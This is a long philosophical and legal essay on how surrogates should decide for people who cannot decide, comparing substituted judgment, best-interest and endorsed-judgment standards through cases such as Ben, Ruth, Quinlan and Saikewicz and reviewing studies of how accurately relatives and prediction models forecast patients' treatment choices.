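# Substituted, Best-Interest and Endorsed Judgment: Standards for Deciding on Someone's Behalf

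## Deciding on someone else's behalf

Surrogate decision-making is deciding for someone who cannot, at that moment, decide for themselves. Parents do it for infants, relatives for unconscious patients, guardians for people with dementia, and lawyers or friends for someone who is away when a decision is due. Anyone who does this needs a standard, a rule about what to aim at. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers have mostly argued over three: what the person would have chosen, what is good for them, and what fits the values they endorse on reflection. The three usually lead to the same decision. For example, a man with appendicitis would choose the operation, needs it to get well, and on reflection wants to live.

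Ben is somewhere without a signal, and nobody can reach him before morning. A friend with authority over his account must use £10,000 of his money tonight. Ben would use it to enter a poker tournament, something he does often and regrets. Paying off his large credit card debt would do him the most good by ordinary measures. But Ben says his money is for his sister's course fees.

Ben is the principal, the person for whom someone else decides. The friend is the agent, the one who decides, who could also be a relative, guardian, lawyer, adviser or machine. Under substituted judgment, the agent chooses what the principal would have chosen if able to decide, so the friend enters Ben in the tournament. Under the best-interest standard, the agent chooses what is best for the principal, so the friend pays off the card. Under endorsed judgment, the agent chooses what best fits the values the principal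 stands behind on reflection, so the friend pays the fees.

Writers use the names of these standards loosely. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) argue that surrogates should promote the life the patient valued. This is effectively endorsed judgment, but they present it as the right reading of substituted judgment. English law also uses "best interests" broadly. In *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, Andersson and Johansson describe how the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the test for every decision, but counts what the person would have wanted among the relevant factors. Two lawyers could therefore both appeal to Ben's best interests and disagree about where his money should go.

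### Choices, preferences, values and interests

A choice is the act of picking an option at a particular time. Ben has made no choice about tonight's £10,000, so the friend can only work out what Ben would choose.

A preference is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states altogether, but most economists did not follow him. There are good reasons to distinguish preferences from choices. People have preferences about which lottery ticket wins, though they cannot choose the winner. They also make choices when they have no real preference, such as which pair of socks to wear. Phillips and Wendler, who give the socks example, see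 no value in guessing which pair a patient who can no longer decide would arbitrarily have picked.

Values are a person's view of what matters. They are more settled than preferences, and people use them to judge both their preferences and their options. Ben prefers the poker tournament when it is on offer, but on reflection wishes he didn't. His taste for poker is therefore a disowned preference, one that moves him to act but that he rejects or regrets. A person can hold a value without being able to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who still cares about her family but is too confused to work out what caring for them requires. Ben isn't confused, but he too holds a value that his own conduct serves badly and that an agent could serve better.

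Values also leave many choices open. Ben's concern for his sister doesn't settle whether to pay this year's fees in full or put half aside for next year, and several options may fit that concern equally well.

An interest is whatever makes a person's life go better. People can have an interest in something they neither want nor care about, such as a dental check-up. How far interests and values overlap depends on one's theory of well-being, and this affects the case of Ben. Courts and clinicians have traditionally applied the best-interest standard generically, considering what a reasonable person would want and goods such as comfort and health. On that reading, the debt comes first. But the idea of what is best for someone does not require this generic reading. If seeing his sister qualify is a large part of what would make Ben's life go well, paying her fees might be in his interest too.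 The description of the case includes the words "by ordinary measures" to set that possibility aside, so that the three answers stay distinct.

### Capacity, autonomy and paternalism

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand and weigh a particular decision well enough to make it oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, nearly all theorists include four abilities in it: to express a choice, to understand the relevant facts, to appreciate that those facts apply to oneself, and to reason about them. Capacity is specific to a decision, so someone may be able to decide who should visit but not be able to choose between two courses of chemotherapy. A wrong finding of capacity leaves a vulnerable person unprotected, while a wrong finding of incapacity takes away someone's power to run their own life. Ben has capacity. He can't be consulted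 tonight because he has no telephone signal, and regretting his gambling doesn't mean he is unable to decide about it.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own decisions and values. The philosopher Dan Brock separates two parts of it: making a decision oneself, and making it according to one's own preferences and values. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, connects these with the two things a person does in appointing a surrogate, naming who will decide and indicating what should guide the choice. When an agent decides for a principal, the principal no longer makes the decision. People disagree about whether the agent can still respect the principal's autonomy by following the principal's preferences and values.

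A person deciding for himself can also have capacity without being fully autonomous. Andersson and Johansson use a demanding sense of autonomy, in which a person endorses only those desires that survive his own critical scrutiny. By that measure, Ben's choice at the poker table is competent but not fully autonomous. The test is too strict for clinicians to use in deciding whose refusals to honour, because many ordinary decisions would fail it.

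Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's will for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good. An act can meet the consent condition even if the person hasn't refused. Ben has neither agreed nor objected, because he knows nothing about what is going on.

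The best-interest standard is not the only one that risks paternalism. The third condition covers values as well as welfare, so a friend who passes over the tournament to pay the fees, knowing what Ben would have said, may also be acting paternalistically. The encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only where someone's chosen means would defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who will also overrule the ends. Paying the fees uses Ben's money for an end he names himself, so it is closer to weak paternalism. Clearing the card because solvency matters more than a sister's education would overrule that end. It is less clear whether either counts as interference at all, since Ben handed over the authority himself.

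### Four situations

How much room a standard has to operate depends on why the principal isn't deciding.

Sometimes the agent can ask the principal. If Ben picks up the phone at nine o'clock and says "poker", the friend may argue with him, but the decision is Ben's. Brock holds that competent people's right to decide for themselves protects poor choices as well as good ones, and sees no inconsistency in honouring a poor choice while calling it a mistake and trying, without coercion, to change it. Standards for surrogates matter here only for the details the principal has left to the agent's discretion.

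In the actual case, Ben is a principal who is temporarily out of reach. A patient under anaesthetic or in a medically induced coma is in a similar position. Unlike Ben, the patient temporarily lacks capacity, but both will return, probably with the same values, and learn what someone did on their behalf. Waiting is therefore often the best option, and the case includes a deadline to rule it out.

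Lawyers dealt with this problem long before hospital ethicists did. Roman law had rules (*negotiorum gestio*) for a person who looks after another's affairs without instructions, such as by repairing an absent neighbour's dilapidated house. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, follows these rules into modern European law, where the cases include buying a stamp for a collector who never asked for it. Depending on the test used, the intervener may recover expenses if he acted usefully, reasonably, or in line with the principal's will and best interest. Under section 677 of the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, the intervener must act as the principal's interests require "in view of the real or presumed will of the principal". This combines two of the standards but gives no rule for when they conflict, as they do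 for Ben. Under the next section, an intervener who should have realised he was acting against the principal's will must pay for any resulting damage, even if he was otherwise blameless. Unlike Ben's friend, these interveners have no authority to act, but they too must decide what to aim at.

In other cases the principal has lost capacity, for example through dementia or a severe stroke. Whoever decides for them can draw on decades of their decisions and remarks, and perhaps on an advance instruction, a direction they gave while able to decide and meant to bind later decisions. People who can no longer decide about their treatment also often have strong current wishes about it, and those wishes still matter even though someone else now makes the final decision.

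Infants, and adults with severe cognitive impairments from birth, have never had capacity. The usual view is that substituted judgment can't be applied to them, because they have never made a decision of the relevant kind, and that only the best-interest standard remains. But a generic list of goods can be too crude. A girl who cannot follow the trade-offs between two treatments may still love dancing, and if one of the treatments would end it, whoever decides for her should know that. Her attachments can't settle the matter alone, though, since she may be set on something that would ruin everything else she cares about and be unable to see it.

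### Why most of the literature is about patients and wards

The question of what to aim at when deciding for someone else also arises outside medicine, and substituted judgment began in English cases about property. Most of the writing is still about patients, largely because of informed consent. Once doctors needed a patient's permission to treat, in the second half of the twentieth century, they needed a way to tell who could give it and a procedure for everyone who could not. Doctors also became able to prolong the lives of very ill people, which left large numbers of patients unable to consent. Phillips and Wendler cite a study in which 47% of patients over 65 needed someone else to make decisions within 48 hours of entering hospital.

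Much of the rest came from guardianship, since a court that puts one adult in charge of another has to give the guardian some guidance. Frolik (2008), in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, raises the possibility that substituted judgment and the best-interests test are new names for ordinary agency and the familiar legal "reasonable person" standard, respectively.

Private agents handling money received much less guidance. Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, quotes earlier scholars who called the role of an agent under a power of attorney "unscripted" and "uniquely directionless". Whitton was the reporter for the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute for American states meant to provide that guidance. West Virginia's enacted version, the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, requires the agent to follow the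 principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known" and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest.

The debate began in medicine, and its origin still shapes it. Hospital cases tend to offer few options, the decision concerns the patient's own body, and the patient will often never recover enough to comment on it. Money can be used for almost anything, including to benefit other people, which makes lawmakers wary. Under the Uniform Act, even a general authority to do everything the principal could do does not cover gifts, which need an express grant. A friend holding a general power could pay Ben's card bill but might not be able to pay his sister's college fees, unless they counted as family maintenance. We assume here that Ben's friend may lawfully do any of the three.

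### Who decides, and how they find out

Choosing a standard is separate from choosing an agent, though the two are easy to confuse. *Deciding for others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) distinguishes the principles that guide a surrogate from those for selecting one. Suppose that Ben's sister, instead of his friend, held the authority over his account. Her stake in the outcome would be a reason to watch her closely or to prefer another agent, but it would not change which option best fits Ben's values. Similarly, under the Uniform Act, an agent who acts with care for the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

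The question of who should decide is related to the question of what standard they should follow. Brock lists several grounds for giving families authority, and these have different implications for the standard. A lawful appointment can give a relative authority without settling what the relative should aim at. But if relatives have authority because they are likely to decide best, we need to know what deciding best means before we can say who is likely to do it.

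A standard sets what would make the agent's decision right, and evidence helps the agent find that decision. One piece of evidence may serve several standards. Phillips and Wendler point out that the life a patient led can indicate what the patient would have done, what is in the patient's interests, or what the patient valued. Similarly, a run of tournament entries in Ben's bank statements suggests what he would do tonight, and the losses show what the habit costs him. If his transfers to his sister stop after each loss, that is some evidence of what he cares about and how poker gets in its way. A sound prediction of his choice is all the agent seeks under substituted judgment, but it can also serve as evidence under endorsed judgment, since people often choose in line with their values.

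Whitton's article describes Douglas, a client who is drawing up a power of attorney that names his wife as agent and his eldest son as her replacement. His wife has shared the family's financial decisions for years, but the son has deliberately not been told how much help each child has received. If he takes over, he will owe his father the same duty but have far less evidence to guide him. Under the Uniform Act, his ignorance even changes what he must aim for, because he must act in his father's best interest wherever he doesn't know his father's expectations. That may be a sensible rule for imperfect agents, but it doesn't show that Douglas's expectations matter less once his son replaces his wife.

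Many objections to substituted judgment are about evidence. Critics who call it guesswork may be right about how little relatives know, and a standard that nobody can apply is a poor instruction for a frightened family. The standard could still correctly describe what the family should be trying to do. Andersson and Johansson make a related point about people who never had capacity. They read Buchanan and Brock as holding that substituted judgment cannot coherently apply to someone who has never formed the relevant preferences. They reply that being unable to know what such a person would have wanted does not make it incoherent to suppose that they would have wanted something. They are right about this, but it doesn't establish that there is a fact to be known. For a newborn, it is hard to say what would make one answer true and another false.

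Ben's friend can go wrong in either of these ways. The friend might aim at what Ben values but enter him in the tournament because they wrongly believe he is proud of his poker. One conversation with the sister might correct that mistake. Or the friend might know about the regret and enter Ben anyway, because that is what he would have done. In that case the friend has the facts right, so anyone who objects will have to argue about the standard.

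## Substituted judgment: what the person would have chosen

Ben's friend enters him in the tournament because Ben would have entered himself. The claim that Ben would have entered is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and every substituted judgment depends on one. Let K describe the imagined conditions in which a principal P decides, and let C(P, K) be the option P would choose from those available in those conditions. Under substituted judgment, the agent ought to choose C(P, K).

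Most statements of the standard specify K with a phrase such as "if able to decide" or "if competent", the usual term in medicine and law for having decision-making capacity. Such a phrase leaves out part of what the friend has assumed about Ben. Ben already has capacity, but the friend imagines him with a telephone signal and also on an ordinary free evening, when he wants to play poker as usual. If K put him at his sister's kitchen table on the morning after a heavy loss, he might well tell the friend to pay the fees. The answer can therefore change with K even if we learn nothing new about Ben.

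### From English estates to American hospitals

In the early nineteenth century, English courts could spend the property of people who had lost their reason only for those people's own benefit. According to Phillips and Wendler, this rule stopped the courts from helping close relatives in need, even when the owner would clearly have wanted to help. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), the court got round the rule by considering what the owner would have wanted done with the money. Judges reasoned the same way in *In re Blair* (1836) and *In re Earl of Carysfort* (1840).

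*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) gives a less flattering account, drawing on the legal history in *Falling Off The Vine* (Harmon, 1990). Relatives were applying for a share of the "surplus income", the money left over after the owner's care. Judges who thought an application reasonable needed a legal fiction that would let them grant it. Sometimes they considered what "any reasonable lunatic" would do, so a reasonable request needed little other evidence. At other times they considered what this particular owner would have done if sane, which required evidence about the owner and left less room for abuse. In effect, the judges disagreed about whether K replaces the owner with a sensible stranger or restores the owner's sanity and keeps everything else the same. Courts later extended the doctrine to people who had never had capacity, for whom judges could only imagine a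 sensible stranger.

American courts carried the doctrine into medicine. Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she fell into a coma and stopped breathing in April 1975. She was left in a persistent vegetative state, and her father asked for permission to disconnect her respirator. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), Chief Justice Hughes of the Supreme Court of New Jersey had no doubt that she could decide to stop the treatment if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understood that she would soon return to the same condition. This K is much fuller than "if competent" because it specifies how long she is lucid, what she knows and what awaits her, but it leaves out what she cares about. Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, treats her as someone who had never told anyone what she would want in such a state.

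In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court of Massachusetts approved a decision to withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had a mental age of under three and lived in a state institution. The court held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, and that one factor in that decision should be his actual present and future incompetence. Phillips and Wendler trace today's usual reading of substituted judgment to formulations like this one.

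We can make sense of the court's seemingly contradictory instruction by imagining a chooser who understands everything deciding for a patient who understands very little, but no such chooser had ever existed. Saikewicz had no past decisions or opinions about medicine for the court to draw on, and a man able to weigh the odds of remission against months of nausea would have led a different life and probably cared about different things. The court based its decision on how treatment would affect the actual patient. It would make him sick, he would not understand why, and staff might have to restrain him. A court applying the best-interest standard could have considered the same effects and reached the same result.

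### How much "if competent" leaves open

The problem extends beyond people like Saikewicz. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard as usually worded is indeterminate, even for patients with long and well-documented lives. They take the wording literally, as referring to what the patient would actually have done if circumstances had been different in some specific way. We can answer that question only if we know what the different circumstances are, and the usual wording specifies just one, that the patient is competent.

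Even the phrase "if competent" is vague. Competence comes in degrees, as Broström and Johansson (2007) note in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, so the imagined patient might be barely able to pass a doctor's assessment or as sharp as she was at forty. The phrase also doesn't specify how much she knows, since people can reason well from poor information, or what mood she is in, which of her past values and commitments she holds, and whether she decides alone or with her family. Any of these could change her choice. Even a surrogate who knew every fact about her life could therefore be unable to say what she would have chosen, because "if competent" may fit several different choices.

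An obvious reply is to imagine the patient with capacity and leave everything else as it is. This works fairly well for Ben, who has beliefs and a mood tonight. For an unconscious woman, who has no current mood, the surrogate has to use one from an earlier time or make one up. Broström lists several candidates for K: the patient when last competent, the patient "at the height of his or her powers", the patient choosing in character, and the patient under idealised conditions.

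The candidates can conflict. Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer of 74, has always accepted hard treatment when it offered a good chance of recovery. She went through chemotherapy in her fifties and a long rehabilitation after a fall, and regretted neither. Now she has spent three weeks in hospital with an infection, in pain and sleeping badly. Her doctors find that she has capacity. She turns down physiotherapy and tells her son that she has had enough of people doing things to her, but nobody mentions surgery. Then she loses consciousness, and a surgeon offers an operation with an even chance of getting her home after some painful months.

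Ruth refuses the operation if K is Ruth when last competent, but accepts it if K is Ruth choosing in character. Both Ruths are competent, and her son can support either answer with things she said and did. He might favour the recent Ruth because she had learned what treatment feels like at 74, which the younger Ruth couldn't know. But what she wanted after three weeks without proper sleep may be a poor guide to what she would want for the next ten years. Neither consideration is about whether she is competent, so the phrase "if competent" cannot help him choose between the two answers.

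Broström and Johansson themselves prefer somewhat favourable conditions, according to Broström's thesis. The surrogate should imagine a patient who is well informed, has thought the matter through and isn't unduly influenced by others. For Ruth, that might mean a good night's sleep, proper pain relief and an hour with the surgeon. This seems better than imagining her at her lowest point, though her son would still have to guess whether the rested Ruth would return to her old view or calmly stand by what she had said since.

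The more favourable the conditions in K, the closer substituted judgment comes to endorsed judgment. If K gives Ben a quiet week to reflect, he may well choose to pay his sister's fees, and the friend who follows substituted judgment would then no longer enter him in the tournament. To keep the two standards distinct, one has to leave some of the principal's ordinary weaknesses in K, perhaps including errors, and then explain why an agent should defer to a choice that depends on them.

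The gap does no harm when every reasonable K gives the same answer. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood when well, when ill and when frightened would refuse it again in any plausible condition. The gap matters in cases like Ruth's, where the person's choices varied with her circumstances. It also affects research on how well relatives predict a patient's choices, because these studies usually compare the predictions with answers to a questionnaire, and answering a questionnaire is only one possible K.

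Broström thinks that a defender of the standard must either argue for a particular K or show that the choice of K doesn't matter, and that either argument must rest on the reason we care about hypothetical choices. This seems right. If the aim is to carry forward the person's will, there is a strong case for using their last competent outlook. If the aim is to serve what the person valued, it is hard to see why their exhaustion should affect the answer. A further question is whether a choice nobody made has any authority.

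### If she were competent, she would not be ill

Another objection concerns the same wording. Phillips and Wendler describe a surrogate deciding about medication for a relative who has had a stroke. If the relative were competent, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke and so wouldn't need treatment for it. Taken literally, substituted judgment therefore seems to require the surrogate to refuse the medication.

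The philosopher Edward Wierenga developed an objection of this kind in 1983 from the case of Brother Joseph Fox, which Nagasawa retells. Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, suffered massive brain damage during a routine hernia operation in 1979 and was left in a vegetative state on a respirator. He had earlier discussed the Quinlan case with his community and opposed using a respirator on someone in Quinlan's condition. He agreed with Pope Pius XII that withdrawing one was justified, but only when the patient was deeply unconscious and beyond hope. A New York judge allowed the withdrawal, reasoning that Fox would direct it if he were competent. Wierenga replied that a competent Fox would be conscious, and so by his own principle would have to object to the withdrawal.

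Applied to Fox, the lucid interval from *Quinlan* would have him wake, learn that he was about to relapse for good, and decide whether to stay on the respirator. Wierenga thought this approach failed too. A man who had just come round against all expectation would have a reason for hope that the real patient doesn't have. He might beg his doctor to leave the respirator on in case the lucidity lasted or another miracle followed. Nothing Fox had said to his community covered that situation.

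Wierenga concluded that surrogates should abandon substituted judgment for a best-interest standard. Barnbaum (1999), in *Interpreting surrogate consent using counterfactuals*, instead proposed repairing substituted judgment with possible worlds, the complete ways things might have been that philosophers use to analyse counterfactuals. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, among the worlds where A happens, B happens in all those most like the actual world. Barnbaum imagines the most similar world in which the patient is able to consent, the "consent world", and considers whether the patient there consents to the treatment *in the actual world*. Fox can then be conscious in the consent world while judging what should happen to him in the actual world, where he is unconscious and beyond hope, so he doesn't have to be conscious and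 unconscious in the same world.

Nagasawa adopts a similar repair but finds Barnbaum's version incomplete because it gives only a necessary condition for valid surrogate consent and gives the surrogate no real role. In Nagasawa's version, the surrogate's consent is valid if and only if the surrogate is legally recognised and the patient in the nearest consent world consents to the treatment in the actual world.

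The repair answers the stroke objection. A healthy woman who writes an advance instruction already does what the repair describes, because she decides while well how she should be treated when she is not. The objection shows that "if competent" is careless wording, because it doesn't distinguish the person who chooses from the person the choice is about. The *Saikewicz* court had already made that distinction, though clumsily, by describing a competent chooser who takes account of an incompetent patient.

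One of Nagasawa's refinements goes too far, however, because it replaces the patient's choice with a belief. Some readers may find it strange for a person in one world to consent to events in another, so he suggests asking whether the competent patient would *believe* that withdrawal was the best option for someone in the patient's actual condition. But people often choose what they don't believe is best for them. Ben might agree that clearing his debt is best for him and still choose poker. An agent who followed the belief would be closer to applying the best-interest standard, with the principal judging what is best.

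Nagasawa also argues that even the repaired standard fails for people who have never had capacity. His example is John Storar, a 52-year-old New York man with a mental age of about 18 months and terminal bladder cancer, whose mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The trial judge found "clear and convincing evidence" that Storar would prefer to stop if he could decide. Nagasawa sees no way to identify the possible world in which this is supposed to be true. We don't know whether that world has different laws of nature or only different facts, or which facts differ, and Storar, like Saikewicz, left no past decisions to reason from. It doesn't help to say that any competent person would stop the transfusions, because competent people disagreed bitterly about the case. Appealing to the average person doesn't help either, because a competent Storar might not have been average. New York's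 highest court was equally doubtful, quoting an expert who compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

Much of this shows only that nobody could know what Storar would have chosen. Nagasawa's last argument goes further and suggests that the judge may have been wrong to say Storar would have refused the transfusions. Two possible worlds might be equally close to the actual one, with Storar refusing in one and accepting in the other. On Lewis's theory, the judge's claim is true only if Storar refuses in all the closest worlds, so in this case it would be false, and better evidence could not have made it true.

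Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that possible worlds may get round the alleged problem, but argue that philosophers have developed the approach without enough grasp of the moral reasons for substituted judgment. Ruth's case supports them. The nearest world in which she can decide is presumably the one that differs least from ours, and the smallest change that gives her capacity might leave her only just awake, sedated, sore and frightened. Nearness fills in K by similarity, and nobody would choose to defer to that Ruth. If we instead measure nearness so that a rested and well-informed Ruth counts as closer, we have chosen K on moral grounds, and possible worlds only give us a tidier way to state that choice.

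### When the person would have picked at random

Ties also occur in cases much more ordinary than Storar's. Suppose Ruth's son agrees to the operation and the hospital offers Tuesday or Wednesday, with the same surgeon and the same risks. Ruth would have had no reason to prefer either day and would have just picked one. If she says "Tuesday" in some of the nearest worlds and "Wednesday" in others, then on Lewis's theory it is false that she would have chosen Tuesday and false that she would have chosen Wednesday. Telling her son to choose what she would have chosen therefore doesn't settle which day he should pick.

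Phillips and Wendler count this against the usual reading of substituted judgment, which seems to imply that every case has one correct answer and that the surrogate must find it. Letting the agent choose any option that the principal *might* have chosen under K removes this burden. Ruth's son can then take either day, but he still can't accept a Friday slot with an inexperienced surgeon, because she would never have agreed to that. If the principal would definitely have chosen one option, the agent must still choose it.

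The change doesn't cover arbitrary picks that are predictable. Suppose Ruth always ticks the first box on a form when she doesn't care about the answer. Then there is a fact about what she would have chosen, and her son may know it. Under substituted judgment, he should choose Tuesday if the hospital's form lists it first, but Wednesday if the order is reversed. Ruth doesn't care which day it is in either case, so it is hard to see what he would be respecting by following the form. If Wednesday is the easier day for him to get off work, he can choose it without wronging her.

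## How accurately a person's choices can be predicted

Even if everyone agreed on which Ruth to imagine, her son would still have to predict what she would choose. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tested how well relatives predict patients' choices. The tests use patients who still have capacity, because an unconscious patient can't supply the right answer. The patient reads about a future illness and states whether they would want a certain treatment. A relative reads the same description separately and predicts the patient's answer. The relative's accuracy is the share of predictions that match.

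A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, the historical baseline for this research, found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time. It covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, summarises the review and quotes a typical scenario. The patient imagines having been in a coma for a few months after a major stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than relatives.

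A later review, by Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar average but a wide spread. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and about half the results fell between 64% and 75%. The 100% result and a 33% result came from the same study of 14 pairs. All eight relatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a verbal description did. These groups are too small to show much about accuracy in general, but the result suggests that relatives may sometimes predict wrongly because they can't picture the illness, even if they know the patient well.

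The two reviews disagree about whether conversation improves predictions. In one study of 300 pairs, included in the review by Clayton and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. A much larger study, of 2,750 pairs, found that discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure but did not reduce their errors. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, describes the same pattern in earlier research.

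### Why raw agreement misleads

Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a third of the time when there are three options. But patients' answers are rarely split evenly, so a relative can do better by always giving the most common answer. If 80% of patients want a treatment, predicting "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, even without knowing anything about the individual patients.

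*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on four stroke scenarios and found 76.5% agreement overall. The first scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been right more often. Five patients would have refused it, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal.

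The study also reports kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if surrogates said "yes" just as often but their answers were unrelated to which patient they were predicting for. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first scenario, patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. With pₒ at 0.96, kappa is only 0.18. In the fourth scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

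When almost everyone gives the same answer, kappa depends heavily on a few unusual patients. It was 0.18 here because surrogates were poor at identifying the few patients who didn't want the drug. Surrogates wouldn't have chosen the wrong treatment for most patients, since nearly all those who wanted the drug had a surrogate who said so. Failing to spot the exceptions is still a serious weakness, because a hospital could have treated the typical patient correctly without asking a relative.

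How researchers score "unsure" answers can also distort the results. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that many studies count "unsure" as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, because hospitals treat by default. Suppose 30 of 100 relatives are unsure and 80% of their patients want the treatment. The researchers would mark 24 of the 30 correct, although none of them made a prediction. If those relatives later learned what the patients wanted, the overall score would rise by only six percentage points. This scoring could hide some of the benefit of conversations between patients and relatives.

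### Predicting without a relative

In their 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues also compared relatives with a simple rule drawn from surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that any patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage over the rule. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because these were easier scenarios about familiar conditions and treatments.

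Characteristics such as age and religion may help predict a person's choices. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built three predictors of this general kind from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. Each predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, reaching up to 70.6% accuracy on people whose data wasn't used in training.

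Comparing the models with the partners is more informative than the 70.6% alone, because both were predicting the same people's answers. An accuracy of 70.6% would be a real gain over always predicting "yes" if 60% of the participants wanted resuscitation, but almost no gain if 70% did. The study also covers only one decision, which people have often heard of, so it doesn't show how well a model would predict Ruth's choice about her operation.

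Language models could in principle predict any decision that someone can describe. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from real cancer patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it correctly predicted about 70% of the others, but with only five examples it got 53% right, barely better than chance. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants agreed with the agent's decisions 86.7% of the time across five scenarios. The patient's outlook was better in two scenarios than in the other three, which involved advanced decline, so a general rule based on outlook might also have scored well.

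A study from August 2026 compared a language-model predictor, trained on dilemmas, with unaided surrogates. The predictor scored 81.7% and the surrogates 55.0%, but the study included only 12 pairs of person and surrogate. If each pair counts equally, one pair going from all wrong to all right would move an average by more than eight points. Asking each pair more questions doesn't fix this, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. The gap of almost 27 points is promising and justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence of how big the advantage would be among other families, especially as these surrogates scored well below the usual 68%.

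### Are personalised predictors unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor has little to offer regardless of how the trials turn out. The proposed predictor is a language model trained further on one patient's emails, messages, posts and other records. She says such a tool has two aims: to match what the patient would have chosen, and to base its predictions on evidence of the patient's own values instead of facts about similar people.

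In her example, Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. She might survive on life support but would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and serious conversation, she had told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse. The model may correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more by reading the conversation, because the prediction leaves out when Alice said it, to whom and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in other people's writing. Her family may wrongly take that answer as evidence about her.

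Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice has spent years repeating her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, but has recently told a friend in private that she doubts it. A model trained on all her messages will probably predict the view she expressed more often. Marchegiani would instead have software find the relevant passages on both sides and show them word for word, with dates and sources, for the family and doctors to weigh. She admits that this exposes more of the private lives of the patient and other people.

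Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal, which they first made in 2024, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. A journal accepted their article before hers, so they are replying to earlier critics with similar worries. They consider the risk that a model falls back on other people's views a technical problem. In their view, developers can adjust how much the patient's own data influences the model and test whether that works. They add that many patients have no surrogate, and that decades of encouraging people to write advance instructions have had limited success. They also object to demanding certainty from a predictor when no relative can provide it.

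Earp and colleagues' case for high accuracy is less convincing. They cite a project by Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers, who interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the two scores aren't comparable, because the simulations' score is relative to how consistently people answer. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a score of 85% means matching only 68% of their answers. Perfect prediction may also be impossible, because people don't always answer the same way twice.

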